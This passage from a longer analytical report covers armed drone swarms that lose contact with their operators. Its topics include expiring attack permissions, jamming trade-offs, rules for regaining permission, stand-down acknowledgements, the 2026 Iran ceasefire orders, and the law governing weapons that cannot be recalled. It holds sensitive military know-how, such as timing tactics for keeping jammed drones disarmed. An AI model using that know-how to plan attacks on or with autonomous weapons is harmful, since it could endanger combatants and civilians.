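If renewals go out every 3 minutes and each drone receives them half the time, a 15-minute permission lapses only after five misses in a row, and a 6-minute one after two. The table compares these lapses with the harm that expiry prevents. To estimate that harm, it assumes that the commander stands the swarm down just after four drones have received a renewal, and that those drones, with 90 minutes of fuel each, are isolated behind a ridge for the rest of the mission.

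| Permission lasts | Share of time wrongly without permission | Drones affected at any moment, out of 40 | Longest time the four isolated drones may attack, added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 25% | 10 | 24 drone-minutes |
| 9 minutes | 12.5% | 5 | 36 drone-minutes |
| 15 minutes | 3% | about 1 | 60 drone-minutes |
| 30 minutes | 0.1% | almost none | 120 drone-minutes |
| No expiry | 0% | none | 360 drone-minutes |

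Having the permission expire after 15 minutes, rather than never, removes 300 of the 360 drone-minutes and leaves about one drone in 40 wrongly disarmed at any moment. Shortening it to 6 minutes removes only another 36 drone-minutes and disarms ten drones. Under these assumptions, about 15 minutes is a reasonable choice.

Lapses would seem more common to a crew than the 3% figure suggests. Over a 90-minute mission, each drone has about a 37% chance of at least one wrongful lapse, and a lapse lasts six minutes on average. That may be too much for drones guarding troops.

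Renewing more often helps when missed renewals are independent of each other. With a renewal every minute, a 6-minute permission would lapse less than 2% of the time. But the operator would transmit three times as often, which is a problem for a unit trying to keep radio silence. Missed renewals are also seldom independent. Jamming that blocks everything for ten minutes will end every 6-minute permission, however often the commander renews it, while a 15-minute permission will last through the jamming if the drone's last renewal was less than five minutes old when it began.

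When drones pass renewals along through chance meetings, part of each renewal's time runs out before it arrives. In the jammed 40-drone example, an order takes about 11 minutes on average to reach a given drone, so a 15-minute renewal would have about four minutes left. A swarm that depends on such meetings needs longer permissions and has to accept the higher ceiling that comes with them.

Letting a drone's permission to attack expire helps most when no order can reach the drone. When drones meet at random, the stand-down order usually arrives before a 15-minute permission would expire. The 39 drones without the order wait about 11 minutes each, or about 425 drone-minutes in total, and expiry would remove only about 30 of those. The order never reaches the four isolated drones, and for them expiry removes 300 of 360 drone-minutes. In both cases, expiry does not help in the first few minutes,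 because a drone that already has its target in view when the commander calls off the attack will probably strike long before its permission runs out.

### Does expiry reward jamming?

An enemy who knows that permissions expire can jam the swarm until they do. If permissions last 15 minutes, a jammer that covers a command post for longer than that would protect it from any drone that needs its permission renewed.

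Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, answered this objection in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute. He argued that enemies already attack sensors, timing, navigation and communications, and that a weapon whose permissions stay unchanged is still affected by those attacks and acts on poorer information. He proposed deciding before the mission which evidence each action depends on, then withdrawing permission only for actions whose evidence has failed. A weapon might lose permission to attack but still be allowed to navigate, watch, track a target, relay messages or go to a designated area.

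Applied to drone D behind the ridge, this might look as follows. The details are an illustration and do not describe a real system.

| Action | What it depends on | Link lost | Link and satellite navigation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, watch the road | Onboard sensors | Allowed | Allowed |
| Relay messages to teammates | Radio contact with teammates | Allowed | Allowed |
| Return | Position | Allowed | Only if the drone can navigate by landmarks |
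| Strike a target the operator confirmed | Unexpired permission, position, unbroken view of the target | Allowed until expiry | Not allowed |
| Strike a target nobody has confirmed | A new decision by the operator | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The jammer still gains something, because D can no longer strike after 15 minutes. But D keeps watching the command post and can report the post's position when it regains contact, so the commander can attack by other means. The jammer also has to keep transmitting, which makes it easier to find.

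This answer works well for a drone that can come home. It works poorly for a one-way attack drone, which has little use apart from its attack and may not have the fuel to return. Such a drone would have to crash somewhere harmless, and the jammer would have defeated it. The opposite policy also has drawbacks, which may fall on people other than the attacker, as they did on the residents of Kyiv in December 2026 if Beskrestnov's account of the Shahed attack is right.

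Oktenli also accepts that a drone without a link might still be allowed to attack some classes of target, if several independent onboard sensors agree on what the target is. Jamming would then protect fewer targets, but the attack would rely on the drone's own recognition, which its operator could not check.

### Getting a permission back

A drone that loses a permission when its information gets worse needs a rule for regaining it when the information improves. Oktenli's article for the Modern War Institute is mainly about the danger of restoring the permission as soon as the readings look normal. In his example, a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to attack, loses its data link and its navigation becomes unreliable, so its software correctly withdraws its widest permission. Then one good position reading arrives, or the link works for a moment, and full permission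 returns at once. An enemy who can switch interference on and off could therefore influence when the weapon is free to attack.

The permission could also switch on and off many times a minute while the readings hover near the limit, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping". Thermostats have long avoided the same fault by turning the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one.

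Under his rule, a drone loses permission as soon as a condition fails. It regains permission only after good readings have lasted for some time, independent sources agree, or the operator gives fresh approval. For example, he says one clean reading should not cancel out 30 seconds of corrupted ones.

Under jamming, a drone can wait much longer to regain a permission if it needs several successful link checks in a row rather than one. Suppose it checks its link every second, and each check succeeds half the time by chance. If one success restored the permission, it would return after two seconds on average. If the drone needed ten successes in a row, the average wait would be 2,046 seconds, or about 34 minutes. Once the jamming stops and 99% of checks succeed, the ten-check rule restores the permission in about 11 seconds on average. These figures assume independent checks, and an enemy who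 pauses the jamming for a full ten seconds would defeat the rule.

Ordinary autopilots already use a simple form of slow recovery for the flight path. If the pilot's signal returns during the first, short stage of ArduPilot's fixed-wing response, the aircraft resumes what it was doing. After the longer stage has sent it home, it keeps flying home until the pilot selects another mode. The multi-rotor version always stays in its fallback mode after the ground station reconnects. An armed drone could follow the same pattern, with a person restoring its permission to use weapons after any long loss of contact.

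Regaining contact with a teammate should never be enough by itself for D to attack, because the teammate may have been cut off for just as long and have no new orders. Even contact with the operator does not prove that the old permission still stands, because the revocation may still be on its way. D should therefore collect all waiting orders and apply any restrictions first, then attack only on a permission that is still valid. After a long break, it should also wait for a renewal signed after the break began. The Department of Defense raises a related case in which a drone receives a command to fire just before its link fails. The Department recommends that the drone and its weapons default to the "planned or expected state" if contact returns, which helps only if planners have decided beforehand what that state is.

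Oktenli would also tie each regained permission to the evidence that justified it. If the operator approved an attack on a truck and the drone lost sight of it behind a barn, the approval should not pass to the next truck that comes out. The approval should also lapse if the drone's software version or orders have changed in the meantime. He wants testers to plot a weapon's permissions over time while they jam and deceive it, to see whether the permissions shrink when they should and whether they return too early. By his account, American rules already require testing against electronic attack, and Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon that cannot finish an attack within its limits to stop or ask its operator, but no standard test records the weapon's permissions.

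Slow recovery has a weakness that the article does not address. If a drone needs 30 seconds of good readings, an enemy who jams for one second in every 25 can keep it disarmed indefinitely while transmitting far less than continuous jamming requires. Oktenli notes that intermittent interference can take fewer resources and be harder to locate. Fresh approval from the operator is the best defence, since a signed renewal takes a fraction of a second to send and fits into the gaps between bursts of jamming, but it cannot help a drone that is out of everyone's range.

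He offers no standard waiting time, and argues that a short-range defence against a mass attack needs a different rule from a loitering munition near civilians. The article is one researcher's proposal, not official policy. It reports no trials, so it doesn't show how often slow recovery would prevent a wrongful attack or leave troops without cover.

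## What a commander can know about who has stopped

An operator who sends a stand-down order and gets no reply cannot tell whether the order or the reply went missing. This matters most when the commander's next step is safe only after the drones have stopped. Suppose drones D and E have permission to strike vehicles on a road behind the ridge, and the commander wants to send ambulances along it. The commander first has to know that D and E have received the stand-down order or can no longer attack for some other reason. Commanders may also need to know this to show that they met their legal duty to call off an attack.

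### The two generals problem

Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s through a story about two generals. Their divisions are camped on hills on either side of an enemy-held valley. They win if both attack at once, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have not agreed on a time, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will. They can communicate only by a messenger who needs an hour to cross the valley and may get lost or be captured.

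General A sends a messenger to tell General B to attack at dawn. The messenger arrives, but A does not know that, so B sends him back with a confirmation. He arrives again, but B does not know that, and B knows A will not attack without the confirmation. B therefore waits for A to acknowledge it, but A cannot know whether the acknowledgment arrives. Even if the messenger gets through every time, the generals never reach a point where both are sure the other will attack.

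Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, prove this by counting messages. Suppose some plan guarantees a joint attack after $k+1$ deliveries. Whoever sends the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so that general must attack either way. Under the plan both generals attack or neither does, so the other general must also attack either way. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and $k$ deliveries are enough. Repeating the argument removes every message. But if no message arrives, B has never heard of the attack, so the plan cannot work.

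The proof rules out a guarantee, but the odds can still be very good. If the enemy catches one messenger in five and A sends ten with the same message, the chance that none arrives is about one in ten million. A could accept that risk and attack at dawn regardless.

### Common knowledge

Halpern and Moses traced the generals' difficulty to a lack of common knowledge. They define knowledge in a way that also works for machines: a machine knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation that would have left the machine with the same records. Write $E\varphi$ for "everyone in the group knows $\varphi$", and $E^2\varphi$ for "everyone knows that everyone knows $\varphi$". A fact is common knowledge when this continues without end:

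$$C\varphi = E\varphi \wedge E^2\varphi \wedge E^3\varphi \wedge \dots$$

A puzzle about muddy children shows why the extra levels matter. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Both know that at least one child is muddy, but Alice doesn't know that Bob knows, because if she were clean, he would see no mud. Their father then announces that at least one of them is muddy, and asks each whether they know that they themselves are muddy. Both say no. Alice reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have said yes, so she must be muddy too. Bob reasons the same way, and when their father asks again, both say yes. If the father had told each child privately, neither could have worked it out.

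An order that drones pass on at chance meetings is like the private version. Each delivery adds at most one level of knowledge, and common knowledge needs infinitely many. *Common knowledge revisited* restates a theorem of Halpern and Moses that when the network may lose messages, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have been common knowledge without any messages. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* adds that the generals can attack together only if their attack is common knowledge between them.

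The theorem does not rule out knowledge that everyone shares from the start. Licensed drivers all know what a red light means, and know that other drivers know it, without exchanging a word. Designers can give drones this kind of shared knowledge by loading the same rule into every drone before take-off, for example that each permission ends at a time stated in the signed order. The commander can then rely on the rule without hearing from the drones, as long as their clocks and software work.

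Halpern and Moses also describe weaker forms of common knowledge, in which everyone learns a fact eventually or within a fixed time. Real networks can often reach these forms, and they are enough when the members of a group don't have to act at the same instant.

### Why stopping is easier than attacking together

Drones can carry out a stand-down order without acting together. In the two generals problem, a general who attacks alone loses the battle, but a drone that stops has done what the commander wants even if the others continue. Each drone therefore needs to receive the order only once, and it can stop without confirmation that any other drone has received it.

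| Message that arrives | What it adds | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The order reaches E | E knows that it must stop | E, in order to stop |
| E's report reaches the operator | The commander knows that E has the order | The commander, before sending ambulances |
| A confirmation reaches E | E knows that its report arrived | Nobody, though it would let E stop repeating the report |

The ambulances need only the first two messages because D and E do not have to know that the commander knows. This avoids an endless chain of confirmations.

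The commander still needs a reply to be certain that E has stopped. Suppose a message has an 80% chance of getting through in each direction. The commander then gets a reply 64% of the time. E never receives the order 20% of the time, and receives it but its reply is lost the other 16%. If the commander hears nothing, the chance that E has stopped is therefore 16 in 36, or about 44%.

The commander should take repeated silence as a bad sign. Three silences in a row suggest that something, such as the ridge, is blocking every message, or that E has crashed. The arithmetic is misleading here because it treats every loss as independent. On that assumption, if the operator sends the order three times and E answers each copy it receives, there is an 83% chance after three silences that E has the order.

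A ceasefire between enemies is closer to the generals' problem than a stand-down order within one swarm is. Each side may fear being the only one to stop, so each may make its own halt depend on the other's.

### How reports travel back

An acknowledgement passes from drone to drone, as an order does, until a copy reaches the operator. When E receives the stand-down order, it signs a short acknowledgement containing its own number, the order's number, the current time and when it last released a weapon. The release time matters because a weapon that E released before the order arrived may still be in the air.

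In the jammed 40-drone example, the last drone receives the order after about 21 minutes on average. If the first drone to receive the order stays in touch with the operator, the last drone's report has to reach that drone. A message takes about 11 minutes on average to reach a given drone, so the report arrives after about 32 minutes.

The final report to arrive may come from a different drone, one that received the order early but met few others afterwards. For an upper limit on the average wait, suppose that no drone reported until all 40 had the order. Gathering reports from every drone at one place takes as long on average as spreading an order from there, because playing the meetings backwards turns one process into the other. Spreading the order and then gathering the reports would therefore take twice as long as spreading the order alone, or just under 43 minutes. The average wait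 for a complete set of reports is thus between 32 and 43 minutes. If the swarm has lost even one drone, the commander will never receive a complete set.

Reports reach the operator well after the order reaches the drones. At minute 10, about half the swarm has the order, but the operator has reports from only about two of the other 39 drones. At minute 15, more than 30 drones have the order, but only about seven to ten reports have arrived, depending on how the estimate treats the slow start.

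Sending a full set of reports over a slow link can also take up most of a meeting. Forty reports, each with 16 bytes of text and a 64-byte signature, come to 3,200 bytes. At the lowest speed the Portuguese Army's radios reached, sending them would take almost 7 seconds of a meeting that typically lasts about 9. Drones should therefore send orders first. They could shorten the reports to one unsigned bit per drone, but a captured drone could then falsely report that its neighbours had stopped.

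Reporting also breaks radio silence. A commander who worries more about detection than about not knowing which drones have stopped can tell them to obey without replying and to report after landing.

### What a commander can claim meanwhile

Before all the reports arrive, a commander could describe the swarm by putting each drone in one of four categories. "Lost" means destroyed, crashed or out of fuel, which is different from lost link.

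| Status | Evidence | What the commander can say | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed stopped | A signed report from after the order | The drone had the order at the stated time | An enemy controls the drone, its software has a fault, or its last weapon is still in flight |
| Permission expired | No report, but the last permission has run out | The drone should no longer attack | Its clock is wrong, or another command post renewed the permission |
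| Lost | A wreck, a teammate's sighting, or no fuel left | The drone cannot attack from the air | The sighting was of a different drone |
| Unknown | None of these | The drone may still attack | |

At minute 10 in the example, the status of nearly every drone is unknown. At minute 15, the permissions issued at minute 0 run out, so about 30 silent drones move from "unknown" to "permission expired" without sending any message. About ten are confirmed. The commander still can't accurately announce that the swarm has stopped, because expiry limits what a drone is allowed to do but doesn't show that it has stopped. An accurate announcement would be "Ten have confirmed, and the permission of the other 30 has run out." The people in the ambulances might weigh the two groups differently.

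A drone can also leave the "confirmed" category, because its report describes the drone's state when it was written, and a later order lifting the stand-down makes the report out of date.

### Iran's orders to stop firing in 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior commanders. Iran's mostly human force then had to keep fighting with broken communications. Under a doctrine called "mosaic defence", local commanders could make their own decisions if the central leadership failed.

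On 1 March, Al Jazeera pressed Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, about attacks on Gulf states that had acted as intermediaries for Iran. He said that what happened in Oman "was not our choice", and that military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and acting on general instructions given earlier. Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026) cautioned that this could also be an excuse. Analysts could not tell from the firing either whether units were acting independently. In The Straits Times' *Iran's waves of cheap drones could show sophistication*, William Alberque of the Pacific Forum suggested that Iran might have left commanders with sets of targets and instructions to strike when they could. The same report noted that the small waves of drones might be meant to use up the defenders' interceptors.

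On 7 March President Masoud Pezeshkian announced that the interim leadership council had told the armed forces to stop attacking neighbouring countries, unless an attack on Iran came from their territory. The council had agreed on this the day before. Harisi, in *Iran's President says forces ordered to stop Gulf attacks*, reported dozens of attacks on Gulf countries after the decision, including three attempts to strike a Saudi oilfield. A unit cut off from its commanders could hardly have checked whether the order's exception applied, because its crew could not tell where the aircraft overhead had taken off.

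One month later, on 7 April, President Trump announced a two-week ceasefire. TWZ's *Trump Agrees To Ceasefire With Iran* (2026) reports that earlier that day the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which controls Iran's ballistic missiles and many of its attack drones, had declared that it was lifting its restrictions on targets. Any unit that received this declaration and then lost contact would have entered the ceasefire with looser orders than it had the day before.

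About two hours after Trump's announcement, Iranian state television read out a ceasefire order from the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, according to Iran International's *Iran's supreme leader orders all military units to cease fire* (2026), which cited CNN. Kurdistan24's *Mojtaba Khamenei Commands Iranian Army and Revolutionary Guard to Stop All Attacks* reported that the order went to both the regular army and the Guards and covered all firing at targets outside Iran. TWZ's *Questions Loom Over Iran Ceasefire* (2026) reported that Iran said it would take time to get word to its units. The Azerbaijani news site Haqqin cited unnamed Iranian media as expecting the Guards' attacks to continue for a couple of hours, because units in underground bases were operating almost autonomously, without telephone or internet.

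Bahrain, Israel, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates warned of incoming missiles shortly after Trump announced the ceasefire. Mroue, Gambrell and colleagues (2026), in *Ceasefire is threatened as Israel expands Lebanon strikes and Iran closes strait*, reported that the missile fire stopped for a time. Iranian state television then announced an attack on an oil refinery on Iran's Lavan Island, and shortly afterwards the Emirates' air defences fired at an incoming Iranian missile barrage. Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Kuwait claimed to have intercepted a total of 86 drones and 21 ballistic missiles that day, according to figures collected by Phillips (2026) in *Trump's Iran ceasefire rocked within hours amid reported missile, drone attacks*.

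American crews seem to have been easier to reach. TWZ reported that at least one B-52 bomber returned to its base in England with weapons still under its wings, apparently because the ceasefire had cancelled its mission.

### Why the firing continued

Slow delivery of the order could explain fire in the first few hours, but it explains the later fire less well. State television had read out the order by about 4:45 in the morning in Tehran, and the attack on the refinery came at around 10, according to NPR's *A fragile U.S.-Iran ceasefire shows cracks as attacks continue across the region* (2026). If units needed only a couple of hours to hear, most should have known by then. Some drones may already have been in the air when the order went out, since a drone flying at 180 km per hour needs four hours to cover 720 km. But flight time is a weak explanation for the drones Kuwait reported on Wednesday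 morning, because Kuwait is close to Iran.

Deliberate fire fits the sequence better, because the barrage on the Emirates followed the refinery attack so closely. Israel denied attacking the refinery, but Iran may not have believed the denial. Later attacks were more clearly deliberate. Reuters' *Iran's Revolutionary Guards set up covert Iraqi cells to attack Gulf neighbors* (2026) cites three Iraqi sources who said that small cells in Iraq launched at least seven drone attacks on Gulf states between 20 April and 17 May. The Guards had created the cells to avoid detection, so it is unlikely that they attacked because they missed a ceasefire order.

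The Guards rejected both explanations. On 9 April they said that Iran had launched no missiles "during the ceasefire hours" and blamed Israel or the United States for any attack that had happened, in a statement carried by Orinoco Tribune's *IRGC*. This conflicts with the Gulf states' accounts and fits poorly with Iran's own warning about slow delivery. In June 2025, Iranian officials similarly denied a claim by Israel's prime minister that Iran had fired three ballistic missiles after an earlier ceasefire took effect, according to Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, June 24, 2025, Morning Edition* (2025).

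The terms were also in dispute, so a unit that had received the order might still have thought it could fire. Neither Washington nor Tehran said when the ceasefire would begin, according to Euronews' *Iranian attacks continue in the Gulf, raising questions about ceasefire*, so the meaning of "ceasefire hours" is also unclear. Pakistan, the mediator, said the ceasefire covered Lebanon. Israel and the United States said it did not, and Israel struck more than 100 targets there within ten minutes on 8 April. Fars, a state-backed Iranian news agency, complained that Israel was still attacking despite an agreement "on all fronts", according to The Jerusalem Post. Iran had accepted the ceasefire only on condition that attacks on Iran stopped.

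Divided authority is the most convincing explanation for the failure in March. Pezeshkian's council had no clear power over the Guards, who had answered only to the supreme leader. In April the order came from the supreme leader, so a unit had less reason to doubt it. It also had more effect, at least towards Israel, which reported no further Iranian bombardment until June, according to PBS's *Israel says Iran launched missiles in first bombardment since fragile ceasefire*. But the United States had also stopped its strikes by then, which removed a reason to fire, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from who gave the order.

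The Institute for the Study of War judged in its *Iran Update Special Report, April 18, 2026* (2026) that by 18 April the Guards' commander, Ahmad Vahidi, and his inner circle had probably taken control of both the fighting and Iran's negotiating position. In October, AGSI's *Who Authorized Iranian Strikes Against U.S. Vessels?* returned to the question of who was in charge, this time over the 7 July strikes on American warships.

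Several of these causes probably operated at once. Slow delivery may explain some of the fire before dawn on 8 April, but retaliation and disputed terms better explain the fire later that day.

### From missile crews to drones

The Iranian case is weak evidence about how fast an order travels. Nobody seems to have published when any unit received the order of 8 April, so we can't tell whether a unit ignored the order or had not yet received it. Most of the orders also went to crews who launch weapons and can doubt, reinterpret or refuse an order, whereas a drone's software applies any order that passes its checks unless something has gone wrong. In a swarm, divided authority would produce conflicting signed orders, which the drones can detect.

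The case is better evidence of the harm that uncertainty does. On 8 April hundreds of ships were waiting to pass the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had largely closed during the war. Only three crossed that day, by one count that NPR cited. Iran's threats and its dispute with Washington over whether the strait was open explain much of this. But Erik Broekhuizen, a ship broker, told NPR that nobody knew whether all the regional commanders had "gotten the memo" to stop attacking vessels. Like an ambulance driver on the road behind the ridge, a ship's captain in the strait needed to know whether everyone had stopped attacking.

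Drones could leave better records than Iran's missile crews did. Each drone can log every order with the time it arrived, and drones that exchange lists when they meet can store copies of each other's. Suppose E compares lists with D at minute 8 and destroys itself in an attack at minute 11. D's copy would show that E did not have order 4, the revocation, three minutes before the attack. If the copy did include order 4, investigators would know to look for a fault in E's software.

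## What law and policy require of weapons that cannot be recalled

Suppose a commander calls off a strike, but the order never reaches drone E and it attacks. The law of armed conflict places duties on states, commanders and operators, not on the drone, so whether anyone broke the law depends mostly on what they decided before E lost contact.

### The duty to cancel an attack

The main rule is Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that extended the Geneva Conventions. It requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A 1987 commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of an airman who has orders to machine-gun troops on a road and finds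 only children going to school.

Russia and Ukraine are parties to the Protocol, but the United States, Israel, Iran and Türkiye are not. Customary law can bind those states too, and the ICRC's 2005 study of it words the duty slightly differently, saying each side must "do everything feasible" to cancel such an attack. That wording matters for a swarm because operators can usually still reach a drone that has lost its link. An operator who transmits the cancellation order once and gives up has hardly done everything feasible if a courier drone could deliver it in four minutes.

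Orders to stop attacking because of a ceasefire fall under rules other than Article 57. The Hague Regulations of 1907 require a government to notify its troops of an armistice in good time, and fighting stops on notification or on a date the parties have fixed. In April 2026, Washington and Tehran named no time for the fighting to stop. If both sides' drones carry permissions that expire, the parties could start the ceasefire after the last permission runs out, and no drone would need a message.

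### Whether the duty ends at launch

When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty to cancel applies only to people with the "authority and practical possibility" to do so. On this reading, an operator who cannot reach drone D has no duty to cancel its attack until contact returns. Long practice supports the British view, since the Protocol does not ban artillery even though nobody can recall a shell.

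The opposing argument is that a shell lands within a minute or two, while a drone may search for hours before it attacks. If commanders could escape the duty by choosing a weapon they cannot reach, the rule would favour the least controllable weapons. But Article 57(2)(a) requires all feasible precautions in the choice of weapons and tactics, and Article 51(4) prohibits attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. Under these provisions, a commander who expects to lose contact would have to meet the duty in advance, by limiting what the drone may attack, where, and for how long.

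The time limit matters because the facts that made a target lawful can change. If such changes come at random and take an average time $T$, the chance that one has happened by time $t$ is

$$1 - e^{-t/T}$$

If $T$ is ten hours, for example, the chance is about 0.2% for a shell that flies for a minute, 2.5% for a drone at the end of a 15-minute permission, and 33% for a drone that has searched for four hours.

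The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a contribution to the UN talks on autonomous weapons, proposed that these weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus carrying soldiers is a military target until it returns to civilian use, a change that a drone out of contact may not detect. Even under the proposal, limits on time and area are still necessary because refugees may shelter beside a tank, or its crew may surrender.

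The two readings of Article 57 can be reconciled, because an operator can be blameless for failing to cancel an attack while the commander is at fault for launching a weapon with limits that were too loose. It is still disputed whether a commander who has both recallable and unrecallable drones must use the recallable ones. Protocols to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons define feasible precautions as those that are practically possible, considering humanitarian and military circumstances. A commander short of drones, or facing heavy jamming, could therefore justify using unrecallable drones when that choice would otherwise be hard to defend. No court seems to have decided such a case.

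### Drifting mines and spent torpedoes

Governments had already regulated weapons beyond recall in 1907. During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, naval mines broke loose and drifted into shipping lanes, where they went on killing civilians after the fighting ended. The Hague Convention VIII of 1907 responded with three rules:

- Navies may lay unanchored contact mines only if these become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them.
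- Anchored contact mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose.
- Torpedoes must become harmless once they have missed their target.

None of these rules depends on a message reaching the weapon. The one-hour rule works like a permission that expires, except that the hour starts when control of the weapon ends, not when the commander signs the permission.

The torpedo rule is the closest match for a one-way attack drone. A drone that followed it would not look for another target after missing its own, but Beskrestnov says the Shahed keeps searching after it loses guidance.

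The comparison has limits. The Convention covers only contact mines and torpedoes, it applies only if every state in the war has joined it, and Russia never did. A drone may also be able to tell a tank from a bus, while a contact mine explodes against any ship that touches it. If drones' recognition works, that is a reason to allow them more freedom than mines.

Drones' speed is a reason to allow them less time than drifting mines. In an hour, a mine drifting at one metre per second travels 3.6 km, while a drone flying at 30 metres per second travels 108 km. The 1907 rules set a one-hour deadline for drifting mines but not for mines that stayed on their anchors, whose positions their owners knew. By analogy, a drone that cannot leave a small area might be given permission for longer than one that searches freely.

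A drone over land is also harder to make harmless than a mine at sea. A mine can sink or disable its fuse, but a drone that stops attacking still has to come down somewhere with its explosives. The mechanism meant to make a weapon harmless may also fail. In March 2022 Turkish divers disabled a mine that had drifted close to the Bosphorus, and Russia and Ukraine blamed each other for the mines adrift in the Black Sea.

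A later treaty set maximum failure rates. Under the 1996 mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. Meeting the second limit depends on a backup, such as a battery that runs out. Drones would need a similar backup, because if expiry failed on one drone in ten, a swarm of 40 would have four that could still attack.

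### Directive 3000.09

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, includes a rule written specifically for lost communication links. The directive, which took effect on 25 January 2023, sets the department's policy on weapons that can act without an operator.

The directive divides weapons according to who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon designed so that people can stop it.

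| Rule | Weapons it covers | Effect on drone D, cut off behind the ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attacks within the time, area and other limits the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator | Autonomous and semi-autonomous | D must stop when it reaches a limit, because it cannot ask |
| After losing communications, do not select and engage targets that an operator has not already selected | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms | D may still strike the truck its operator chose, but no others |
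| Let operators intervene before damage becomes unacceptable | Operator-supervised autonomous weapons | Nobody can intervene while D is out of contact |
| Senior officials must approve development and, later, use in the field | Autonomous weapons, with exceptions such as some defences of bases and ships | Officials can examine D's behaviour without a link beforehand |

The ban on choosing new targets after losing the link does not apply to autonomous weapons, which may go on selecting targets within their limits. For these weapons, the department relies on the senior review and the rule on time and area. Under the directive, losing its link would narrow what D could attack if it were semi-autonomous, but not if it were autonomous.

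Neither rule deals directly with an order that changes while D is out of contact. Suppose the commander allows D to strike a truck until 14:00 but cancels the strike at 13:50. If D strikes the truck at 13:55, it has kept to its time limit, its area and the operator's choice of target. The attack arguably breaks the first rule because it no longer fits the commander's intentions, but designers can only make D follow the intentions it has received. In practice, the protection therefore depends on how tight the limits were at launch.

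The DoD directive excludes mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities. A fibre-optic drone that a pilot steers into its target probably counts as a hand-guided munition. An unarmed scouting swarm is excluded even if its reports lead directly to strikes. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

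The Pentagon may already have changed the text. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that, according to CSIS. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July, and no reliable report of its publication has appeared since, so the 2023 edition is the latest public version as of December 2026. The article called for the update to sharpen the definitions, because people often confuse semi-autonomous with operator-supervised weapons. For a drone without a link, that distinction would determine whether it may choose new targets.

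The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, anticipates systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor them, and raises the possibility of "completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. But a person with no link to a drone can neither monitor it nor take part in its decisions. A bill in Congress would put some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Putting those rules into law would make them harder for a later secretary to drop.

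### Testing a weapon that has lost its link

DoD Manual 5000.101 sets out how the department tests AI-enabled and autonomous systems in realistic conditions and with live weapons. According to Oktenli's article for the Modern War Institute, the tests must cover electronic attack that adapts to its target, inputs designed to deceive the software, and weaknesses in the system's data, models and sensors. Testers must also examine, throughout a system's life, how it behaves when parts of it fail or work badly. The directive also requires testing against adversaries who adapt and use realistic countermeasures.

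These rules should expose a drone that attacks the wrong object under jamming, but they might not expose one that attacks the right object after its permission has been cancelled, because its sensors and software would all be working. Testers could check for this by cutting the link, revoking a permission, and recording the last moment at which each drone would have fired. Oktenli's proposal to plot a weapon's permissions during an attack would produce such a record.

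Checking that each drone in a swarm meets its specification does not prove how the group will behave, as Verbruggen pointed out in a paper hosted by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. Group behaviour arises from how the drones react to each other and to their surroundings, so errors are hard to find and reproduce. She thought the problem might be solvable. She also found in the research that, in most situations, operators should not expect reliable communication with every drone, and that many commands work indirectly, by changing how individual drones respond.

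Those findings weigh against any policy that relies on an operator steering the swarm out of trouble. They matter less for a stand-down order, because a check inside each drone can control whether it is allowed to release a weapon. Testers can verify that check one drone at a time, even if they cannot predict the formation in which the swarm will turn back.

Verbruggen compared two American air-defence systems to show how much control people can exercise beforehand. Commanders of the Aegis naval system write rules for each mission limiting how it may act, while operators of the land-based Patriot choose between pre-programmed modes. The Aegis rules capture more of the commander's intent. Swarm planners can likewise restrict the modes, area and time of use, and lawyers can then review those limits before launch.

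She also questioned whether it is fair to hold operators fully responsible for a swarm they struggle to control. Britain's reading of Article 57 partly addresses this concern, because an operator who could not cancel the attack would not be to blame for failing to. Responsibility would then fall on whoever set the limits and approved the launch, since they had the time and authority to set stricter limits.

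### The UN talks

Since 2017 a group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. The group's mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to write a set of elements for a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). These are weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks.

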